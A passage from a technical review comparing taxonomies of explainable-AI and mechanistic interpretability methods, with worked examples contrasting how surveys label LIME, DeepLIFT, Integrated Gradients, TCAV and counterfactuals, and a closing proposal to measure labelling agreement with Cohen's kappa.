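Locality and comprehensiveness also overlap heavily. In 9 of the 11 rows of Bereska and Gavves' table, the method is local and partial, global and comprehensive, or can be either on both axes. One exception is the logit lens, which converts a language model's intermediate activations into predictions of the next word. Bereska and Gavves class it as global but partial. The other is sparse autoencoders, which they class as both local and global, but comprehensive. "Comprehensive" describes what sparse autoencoders aim for rather than what they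 achieve, since an autoencoder doesn't show how its features interact and leaves part of each activation unexplained.

Causal nature is the most useful of the four axes because it concerns the evidence a method can provide. Probing and sparse autoencoders are observational, while activation patching is an intervention. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on how language models represent syntax, applies three of the axes to 140 mechanistic papers. It replaces the fourth, comprehensiveness, with a record of the specific methods, and finds more than 80. It also adds studies of how a model develops during training, which a division into intrinsic and post hoc methods easily misses.

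Ferrando and colleagues instead group methods first by what a researcher wants to find out. Some methods locate the inputs or components responsible for a prediction, and others decode the information in a representation. A researcher may need both. For example, if a model has to work out which noun a pronoun refers to, patching might show that an attention head affects the answer but not what information the head carries. A probe might find the gender of each noun in the head's output, but this would not show that the model uses it.

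This scheme also brings together three kinds of attribution that other surveys often separate. One can remove a word from the input, a component from the network or an example from the training data, and see how the prediction changes. Ferrando and colleagues discuss all three under locating behaviour, and treat training examples as another dimension of input attribution. Removing a word or component requires only running the model again, but removing a training example properly requires retraining the model, so researchers usually estimate the effect instead.

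Some forms of component attribution work without removing components. Each component of a transformer adds its output to a running total, which the model converts into scores for possible next words. Ignoring a rescaling step, one can therefore split a score of 5 for "Paris" into, say, 3 from one attention head, 2.5 from another component and −0.5 from the rest. These figures add up to the score, but they leave out any effect a component has on it by changing what later components do.

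Sparse autoencoders are classed under decoding and circuits under locating behaviour, so sparse feature circuits belong to both. This overlap is less of a problem than the one in Räuker and colleagues' taxonomy, which is a tree and so can't place a method in two branches. Here the categories are questions, and one method can answer both.

Rai and colleagues organise their review around three research tasks, which are the study of features, circuits, and universality (the extent to which similar features and circuits appear in different models or tasks). They divide feature studies into targeted ones, where researchers look for a chosen property, and open-ended ones, where researchers try to find out what the model represents. This division separates probing from sparse autoencoders, although researchers use both to examine activations after training. Organising methods by task helps a beginner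 more than listing them by network part, because someone who wants to know whether a model represents sentiment may not yet know where in the network to look.

Universality, the idea that different networks learn similar features and circuits, fits none of Räuker and colleagues' four groups well because it isn't a part of a network. Their closest category is comparing the representations of two networks. Universality matters because many circuit studies use small models, and their results help explain larger models only if similar circuits appear there. Bereska and Gavves report evidence for a weak version, in which networks find solutions based on the same principles, but not for the strong version, in which the same features and circuits always appear.

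*Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao and colleagues, 2023), the broadest of these reviews of language models, classifies methods first by how people adapt the model rather than by the part of the network explained. It separates models that developers fine-tune for a task, typically with up to a billion parameters, from models that people prompt. Under fine-tuning it distinguishes local from global explanations, a division that *Who Owns the Output?* (2025) traces to earlier deep learning. *Towards detecting unanticipated bias in Large Language Models* (2024), which describes the same kind of scheme, places explanations of neurons, hidden layers and modules under global explanations. All four of Räuker and colleagues' parts could therefore fall into one subcategory.

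The top-level division doesn't suit methods that examine the inside of a network. A researcher can train the same probe on a model before and after fine-tuning, and the procedure is the same when the model is used by prompting. Prompted models do allow new kinds of explanation, however, since they can write out reasons for an answer.

A more recent review, *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), keeps local and global as its main categories. It defines a local method as one that constructs a simpler function to explain an output. The definition fits LIME, but the review's local methods also include chain-of-thought reasoning and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model consults documents before answering. These don't fit the definition, because a written argument or a retrieved document isn't a simpler function that imitates the model.

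### Reviews that sort by evidence and use

Two large reviews from 2026 pay more attention to the kind of claim a method can support. Barez and colleagues count an analysis as mechanistic if it both examines something inside the model, such as activations or weights, and supports causal claims through interventions. An ordinary probe meets only the first condition. The analysis can meet both if the researcher then changes the activations along the direction the probe found and measures the output.

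This sensibly makes "mechanistic" a property of a study rather than a technique, but Barez and colleagues don't apply the two conditions consistently. Their summary table lists sparse autoencoders as mechanistic, although training one involves no intervention in the language model. Their formal definition requires examining internal computations but doesn't mention interventions. They explain that they cover descriptive methods in depth because these provide targets for later interventions, which is a good reason to include them but doesn't make them mechanistic by the two conditions.

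Training data attribution fails the conditions more clearly, since many of its methods use gradients or text search and don't examine intermediate representations. Barez and colleagues include it because researchers increasingly combine it with mechanistic analysis. For instance, a researcher might find a feature that makes a model give strange answers, form a hypothesis about the feature's origin, and search the training data for matching examples. This doesn't require a single theory of attribution.

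Barez and colleagues also compare research programmes, such as those seeking a complete account of a model and those seeking immediate safety benefits. They stress that explaining a mechanism doesn't yet give researchers reliable control over it, citing a 2025 review of open problems by Sharkey and colleagues. A scheme based only on parts of the network can't distinguish explanation from control. Räuker and colleagues' taxonomy may group two studies of the same neuron together even if one describes the neuron and the other uses it to change the model's behaviour.

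Several reviews now cover only sparse autoencoders. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), by Shu and colleagues, covers their designs, training, explanation, evaluation and applications. Lamsiyah and colleagues review 138 studies and classify each by how the researchers built the dictionary, what they did with its features, and which language task they studied. The part of the network explained is only one detail of the first criterion, since nearly all these studies concern the same kind of unit.

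One of their examples shows why the task matters. Some researchers strengthen features for a particular language so that a model replies in it, while others remove such features so that a search engine can match documents across languages. A taxonomy based on either the part of the network or the design of the autoencoder would group these studies together, although information about language helps with the first task and hinders the second.

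Lamsiyah and colleagues also separate four claims about a feature: that the autoencoder recovered something that was really there, that the feature's description is right, that the original model uses the feature, and that the feature is useful for a task. Evidence for one claim may not support another. In a test of controlling a model's output language, a direction taken from ordinary activations scored 84.5, while one based on autoencoder features scored 42.3. These scores are evidence about usefulness, not about whether the features were real. The comparison of usefulness is also imperfect because the two selected methods intervened at different layers.

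Interventions can also mislead if they change more than the feature. Suppose an activation is 10, the autoencoder reconstructs it as 9, and one feature contributes 3 to the reconstruction. If a researcher removes the feature and replaces the activation with the rest of the reconstruction, the activation falls from 10 to 6. Removing the feature accounts for 3 of that drop, and the reconstruction error accounts for the other 1. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend an edit that keeps the error, which here gives 7.

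Even a clean intervention may not reveal how the model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues in which patching changed the answer by sending a signal through a path the model didn't ordinarily use. The researchers could claim that their edit caused the change, but they hadn't found the original mechanism. Barez and colleagues' second condition is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a claim about mechanism.

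### Is mechanistic interpretability part of XAI?

Chris Olah, who studied circuits in image networks, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from methods such as saliency maps. That contrast does not distinguish the new field from older research on the inside of networks. Rai and colleagues point out that probing and the analysis of attention came before mechanistic interpretability.

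The argument for treating mechanistic interpretability as a branch of XAI is that it shares XAI's aim and many of its techniques. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) places it within the wider XAI community. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) presents sparse autoencoders as an advance on probing, and automated circuit discovery as an advance on looking at attention patterns. Barez and colleagues trace sparse autoencoders to research on sparse coding in the 1990s, and compare circuit discovery with work from the same decade that extracted simple state machines from recurrent networks. Some researchers find circuits by applying Integrated Gradients to connections inside the model rather than to inputs.

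Bereska and Gavves offer the most support for treating mechanistic interpretability as a separate field. They say it stands out mainly for its ambition to reverse engineer networks completely and its focus on AI safety. A complete account of a model's computation would serve different people from an explanation of why a loan was refused. Bereska and Gavves also want researchers to uncover the features a network actually uses, even if these don't match human concepts. Most XAI definitions require an explanation in terms people understand, so a faithful description of a feature that matches no human concept might not count as an interpretation.

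But a researcher's ambition and motive are not part of the method. If one person patches an attention head to make a model safer and another does the same out of curiosity, they have used the same method and gained the same evidence. Bereska and Gavves also describe the goal of mechanistic interpretability as recovering "human-understandable algorithms and concepts", and treat it as one approach within the wider field of interpretability. Their review therefore supports the view that mechanistic interpretability has distinctive goals more than the view that it is separate from that field.

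The third possibility is that "mechanistic" mainly identifies a community. In a 2024 paper on the word's history, Saphra and Wiegreffe proposed four definitions, some based on technique and others on culture. In the cultural sense, a study may count as mechanistic because of who carried it out. According to Rai and colleagues, the paper also records complaints that mechanistic studies rediscover existing techniques and overlook earlier work. *The Grammar of Transformers* gives some support to the view that the term identifies a community, because the two most frequent approaches in the papers it classes as mechanistic are probing and behavioural tests, neither of which is new or specific to the field.

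Rai and colleagues respond by adopting the broad technical definition, which covers any work that seeks to describe a model's internals. Barez and colleagues' conditions are much narrower:

| Study | Broad definition | Barez and colleagues' conditions |
|---|---|---|
| LIME explanation of a prediction | No | No |
| Probe without an intervention | Yes | No |
| Sparse autoencoder without an intervention | Yes | No |
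| Activation patching | Yes | Yes |

The broad definition is close to what Räuker and colleagues mean by inner interpretability, and under it a lot of older work, including network dissection, is mechanistic. A method's label then doesn't depend on the social circle of the people who use it, but the term loses the emphasis on causes that many researchers value. The narrower conditions keep that emphasis but exclude much of the field's work.

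The branch view is the most convincing account of methods, because researchers in mechanistic interpretability and the rest of XAI freely borrow each other's techniques. The community view better explains why the literatures can seem separate. Ferrando and colleagues list "causal mediation analysis", "causal tracing" and "interchange interventions" as other names for activation patching, so researchers searching for only one of these terms may miss earlier work on the same technique.

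## One method, several labels: where the taxonomies disagree

Surveys often label the same method differently. Speith compared eleven papers from 2019 to 2021 that contain taxonomies of explanation methods. He chose papers he considered representative and did not search the literature systematically, so his comparison shows how taxonomies can differ but not how common each difference is.

In his 2022 review, Timo Speith distinguishes four ways to build a taxonomy of explainability methods. Samek and Müller classify methods mainly by how they work, and McDermid and colleagues mainly by what they return. Five papers use several separate criteria, such as whether a method is post hoc and whether it is local. The other four papers, including one by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, start with some of these criteria but end with overlapping categories: simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation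 and local explanation.

Speith thinks that these approaches suit different readers. People who develop new methods want to know how existing ones work, while someone who adds explanations to a product usually knows what kind of explanation its users need. But anyone who consults more than one survey has to work out how the labels relate:

| Survey | LIME | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT | TCAV | Counterfactuals |
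|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samek and Müller | Surrogate | Local perturbations | Leveraging structure | Meta-explanation | – |
| McDermid and colleagues | Feature importance, perturbation-based | Feature importance, gradient-based | Feature importance, perturbation-based | – | Example-based |
| Angelov and colleagues | Surrogate | – | – | Concept model | – |
| Belle and Papantonis | Simplification | Feature relevance | Feature relevance | – | Local explanation |
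| Vilone and Longo | Mixed | Visual | Visual | Numerical | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | Attribution, local | Attribution, semi-local | Attribution, semi-local | Attribution, global | Rule, local |

The last row comes from Zhang and colleagues' overview table, and the others from Speith's comparison. A dash means that he lists no label.

### Three kinds of mismatch

Some of these labels are different words for the same class. "Simplification" here means building a surrogate model, so Belle and Papantonis, Samek and Müller, and Angelov and colleagues all put LIME in the same class. Burkart and Huber's *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) also classes LIME as a local surrogate. Speith finds "simplification" misleading because it could also mean simplifying the original network. "Feature importance", "feature relevance" and "attribution" are more obviously synonyms.

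Surveys also use the same word for different classes of methods. Zhang and colleagues call plain gradients a form of attribution, but *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* reserves the word for scores that add up to the prediction. In the small network that outputs the gap between x₁ and x₂, the gradient's two components at (3, 1) add up to 0, but the output is 2. Under the stricter definition, they measure influence but are not an attribution.

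Other labels differ because they describe different aspects of a method. "Surrogate" describes how LIME gets its scores, "feature importance" describes the scores, and "mixed" describes the format in which the user sees them, so all three can be right. TCAV's labels are mostly compatible too. "Numerical" describes its format, "attribution" describes its content, and "concept model" indicates that the scores are for concepts rather than input features. Only "meta-explanation" is doubtful, because TCAV doesn't analyse existing explanations.

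Even within a single survey, the criterion for classifying a method may change. Speith notes that Belle and Papantonis list counterfactuals as local explanations in their overview but describe them in their section on simplification.

A conflict is more serious, because it requires two surveys to give incompatible answers to the same question. To see how many conflicts the table contains, one can compare the surveys two at a time for each method. LIME has six labels, which makes 15 pairs, and the whole table has 44:

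| Method | Pairs | Same answer | Different words | Different questions | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 15 | 1 | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 10 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT | 10 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| TCAV | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Counterfactuals | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 44 | 2 | 9 | 30 | 3 |

When a survey answers two questions about a method, the count uses whichever question both surveys in the pair answer. Of the 42 pairs that don't match, 39 differ only in wording or in the question they answer. The other three are conflicts. McDermid and colleagues disagree with Samek and Müller over Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, and with Zhang and colleagues over counterfactuals.

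Counting the conflicts involves some judgement, because different labels can be compatible. McDermid and colleagues call LIME "perturbation-based", for example, which is compatible with "surrogate" because each label describes one of LIME's two steps. Conflicts may be less common among methods in general, since Speith uses these five as examples of inconsistent labelling.

### Why DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients swap places

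Speith reports that McDermid and colleagues call DeepLIFT perturbation-based and Integrated Gradients gradient-based. Samek and Müller instead appear to put Integrated Gradients under local perturbations and DeepLIFT under methods that use the model's structure.

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT both compare an input with a baseline, and both use an average slope instead of the gradient at the input. For the network whose output rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the line from x = 0 to x = 2 and gets 0.5. DeepLIFT uses only the two ends of the line, where the output differs by 1 and x differs by 2, so its slope is also 0.5. Both methods multiply this slope by the change in x, which gives x a score of 1.

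This similarity makes both sets of labels possible. Integrated Gradients calculates ordinary gradients, but at many changed versions of the input. DeepLIFT measures how each neuron responds when the whole input changes, but combines these responses layer by layer.

The formulas in Zhang and colleagues' survey show how close the methods are. In both, a feature's score is the change in that feature multiplied by a slope. Integrated Gradients uses the average gradient along the line. DeepLIFT works back through the layers as an ordinary gradient calculation does, but for each neuron's slope it uses

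(σ(z) − σ(z′)) / (z − z′),

where σ is the function that the neuron applies, z is the total it receives for the input, and z′ is the total it receives for the baseline.

The two methods give identical scores if the network has one hidden layer and its output is the weighted sum of that layer's outputs. Each hidden neuron's total then changes at a steady rate along the line, so its average slope equals this ratio. In deeper networks, the totals in later layers may not change steadily, and the scores can differ.

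Suppose that x₁ and x₂ are never negative and the baseline is (0, 0). One network has a single neuron that computes relu(x₁ − x₂ − 1). Another network first computes h = relu(x₁ − 1) and then relu(h − x₂). The two networks always give the same output, which is 0 at the baseline and 1 at (3, 1). Three methods give these scores for x₁ and x₂ at (3, 1):

| Method | One-neuron network | Two-neuron network |
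|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| Setting one input at a time to 0 | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 |

In the one-neuron network, the neuron's total rises from −1 to 1 while its output rises from 0 to 1, so DeepLIFT uses a ratio of 0.5. The change of 3 in x₁ gives a score of 1.5. In the two-neuron network, the total for h rises from −1 to 2 while h rises from 0 to 2, which gives a ratio of ⅔. The ratio for the last neuron is 1, so x₁ scores 3 × ⅔ × 1 = 2.

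DeepLIFT can distinguish these two networks, but a method that only changes inputs and observes outputs can't, so Samek and Müller's label for DeepLIFT is the better one. McDermid and colleagues define perturbation-based methods as ones that alter input features and observe how the output changes. That definition fits the last row of the table, but someone who expected DeepLIFT to work this way might try to use it on a model whose internals they can't see.

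*Unbox the black-box for the medical explainable AI* groups DeepLIFT with backpropagation methods, which it describes as measuring gradients, although DeepLIFT uses ratios instead. DeepLIFT fits neither of McDermid and colleagues' two classes of feature importance methods well.

Samek and Müller classify Integrated Gradients differently from McDermid and colleagues, but the two classifications are largely compatible. Samek and Müller count gradients as a test of local perturbations, so their class is broader.

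That leaves two conflicts in 44 pairs, over DeepLIFT and counterfactuals. McDermid and colleagues treat a counterfactual mainly as an alternative input, while Zhang and colleagues focus on the condition that separates the two decisions and discuss counterfactuals together with a method that produces rules such as "the network chose this class because these features are present and those are absent". The same counterfactual can be read either way, and the labels conflict only because each survey assigns a method one type of explanation.

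### Merged lists and fact sheets

Researchers have proposed several ways to make the taxonomies more consistent. Schwalbe and Finzel tried to merge them. They searched Google Scholar for combinations of terms such as "XAI", "taxonomy" and "toolbox", checked the titles of the first 300 results of each search, read the promising abstracts, and followed references to further reviews. They reviewed more than 70 surveys published between 2010 and early 2021. From these they collected the properties by which surveys describe methods, identified synonyms, and arranged the properties in the order in which someone would build an explanation system:

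- The problem definition covers the model's task and how interpretable the model already is.
- The properties of the explanator, the component that provides explanations, cover its input, its output, how users interact with it, and any formal constraints.
- The metrics include some that need no human judgement, some that need people to judge explanations, and some that need a test of the complete system with its users.

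The result is a tree of properties rather than methods, so a method can have a value on many branches. This deals with most of the mismatches in the comparison table by merging synonyms, such as "surrogate" and "simplification", and putting different questions on separate branches.

The additional detail can also help a user choose a method. RISE, for example, randomly dims regions of an image and measures how the score for a class changes, so it needs a numerical score. Inductive logic programming, which learns logical rules from examples, needs yes-or-no answers. If a model returns only "approve" or "refuse", inductive logic programming suits it and RISE does not, but a user can't tell this from labels such as "post hoc".

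The main drawback of Schwalbe and Finzel's taxonomy is its size. Classifying a method means answering many questions about it, and any answer can be wrong. Schwalbe and Finzel themselves seem to have mixed up partial dependence and ICE plots. They call the taxonomy complete, but only with respect to relevant properties that the literature had already considered. It also doesn't settle whether DeepLIFT is perturbation-based, because people can agree on a list of properties and still disagree about which ones a method has.

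Sokol and Flach's fact sheets take a similar approach. A sheet describes one method by more than 30 properties, so a reader can compare two methods line by line. Speith points out that such a long list no longer gives an overview, though he grants that Sokol and Flach weren't trying to create a taxonomy. Describing the 381 papers that Adadi and Berrada reviewed with 30 entries each would take 11,430 entries. Two people could still fill in the same sheet differently.

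### Combined axes, a database and a decision tree

Speith wants a scheme with fewer questions. He keeps the three familiar ones (post hoc or intrinsic, model-agnostic or model-specific, and local or global) and adds how a method works, what it results in, and the format of its output. He leaves room for others, such as the type of input data.

A method can have more than one label on many of these axes, so LIME can be both a surrogate and a feature relevance method. DeepLIFT could be labelled as using both perturbations and the model's structure, which would remove the conflict between Samek and Müller's classification and that of McDermid and colleagues. The double label would make a search for perturbation-based methods less precise, but also filtering for model-agnostic methods would exclude DeepLIFT.

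However, combining the categories creates new inconsistencies. Speith says that counterfactuals result in feature relevance, a label that none of the surveys in the comparison table gives them. He could also have classed them as examples under his scheme. He takes the structure category from Samek and Müller, who discuss gradients under local perturbations, but he describes gradients as a popular way to use a network's structure. His description would put Integrated Gradients in the structure category with DeepLIFT. Researchers who combine categories from several surveys therefore also have to agree on what each category includes.

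Speith makes two further proposals but does not carry them out. One is a searchable database that labels every method on each axis. It would let a psychologist search by type of explanation and an engineer by the access a method needs. It would also expose disputed labels, which are hard to notice when they are in separate papers. But he estimates that researchers publish well over several hundred XAI papers a year, so someone would have to keep adding to it.

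He also proposes a decision tree that leads people to a method through a series of questions. An early question might be whether the system already exists or still has to be designed. Different fields could have different trees, since a post hoc method that is acceptable for film recommendations may not be when lives are at stake.

Arya and colleagues built a taxonomy from questions that developers might ask when choosing a method. Schwalbe and Finzel describe it as the practical, tree-like basis of an IBM toolkit whose eight methods cover explanations of data, interpretable models, and local and global post hoc explanations. The taxonomy's main advantage over a list of properties is that users don't need to learn the field's terms first.

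Anyone with several needs has to go through a tree's questions once for each, as a hospital would if it wanted a picture for doctors and a rule for auditors. A user who misunderstands an early question can also miss a suitable method. Arya and colleagues try to ask each question only once. Speith would allow the same question in several places, so that people with different purposes can reach the same method. This makes his tree more useful as a guide but less like a taxonomy, because a method can then appear in more than one place.

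### Mathematical definitions

Barbiero and colleagues object that existing taxonomies rely mainly on "subjective preferences", and they try to replace informal definitions with mathematical ones based on category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes processes by their inputs, outputs and connections to one another. In their framework, an explanation is either a set of sentences in a formal language, such as "if it flies and is not an animal, it is a plane", or an interpretation that gives such sentences a meaning.

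This approach separates an explanation's content from its format. LIME's bar chart and Grad-CAM's heatmap both score the relevance of each item in a list of features or pixels. If the lists are the same length, one can convert either kind of explanation into the other. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that a user study comparing bar charts with heatmaps tests the visual format, not how much the two kinds of explanation can express. LIME and Grad-CAM may still give different scores for the same input, and this comparison doesn't show which scores are more faithful.

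The definitions work less well for sorting methods. Barbiero and colleagues define a post hoc explainer as one that receives the trained model's parameters, inputs and outputs, just as a model-specific explainer does. Read literally, this implies that every post hoc method is model-specific and that LIME is not post hoc. Allowing a post hoc explainer to ignore the parameters would not solve the problem, because a model-specific explainer could then ignore them too, and LIME would be both model-agnostic and model-specific.

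Barbiero and colleagues also separate forward methods, which use a model's parameters, from backward methods, which use the gradient of the training loss with respect to those parameters. They give gradient saliency as an example of a backward method, but it uses the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels, so it doesn't fit the definition. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT don't use the training loss either, so the distinction can't be used to decide how to classify them.

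A taxonomy with formal definitions can still misclassify methods. Barbiero and colleagues list some concept-based methods as model-agnostic, including one by Ghorbani and colleagues that finds concepts automatically and tests them the way TCAV does. That method needs activations from a hidden layer, so it can't work from inputs and outputs alone. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that readers have to deal with abstract structures. It would be easier to justify asking this of readers if the formal definitions classified familiar methods more reliably than informal ones do.

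### Uptake and agreement

Later works suggest that these proposals have been only partly adopted, at best. Speith mentions Sokol and Flach's intermediate classes, such as explanations for a cohort of inputs, but leaves out most of their properties. Barbiero and colleagues (2023) discuss the taxonomies of Das and Rad, Palacio and colleagues, and Molnar, but not the combined ones by Speith and by Schwalbe and Finzel.

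*XAIR*, a review of reviews organised by the stages of software development, cites Speith as well as Sokol and Flach. Yet its section on designing explanations has parallel headings for feature importance, white-box models, example-based explanations and visual explanations, which again mixes content, model type and format. These headings may only be meant to organise the text, and three works are too few to show how widely researchers use the proposals.

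Published labels are also poor evidence of whether a proposal would make people classify methods more consistently. Each survey in Speith's comparison used its own definitions, so a mismatch may come from the definitions or from how someone applied them. A better test would be to give several people the same definitions and methods and measure how often their labels agree. Danilevsky and colleagues did part of this by having at least two reviewers classify each of their 50 papers.

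The percentage of matching labels would be misleading when nearly all methods belong to one class. In Zhang and colleagues' table, 51 of the 59 papers describe passive methods. Two people who each gave the label "passive" to 51 papers at random would agree on about 77% of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

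Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the two people agreed on 90% of the papers, kappa would be about 0.57. The same 90% on a question with four equally common answers would give 0.87, because chance would produce only 25% agreement. Researchers could run this test with and without one of the proposed schemes, and include methods that are hard to classify, such as DeepLIFT, as well as easy ones.
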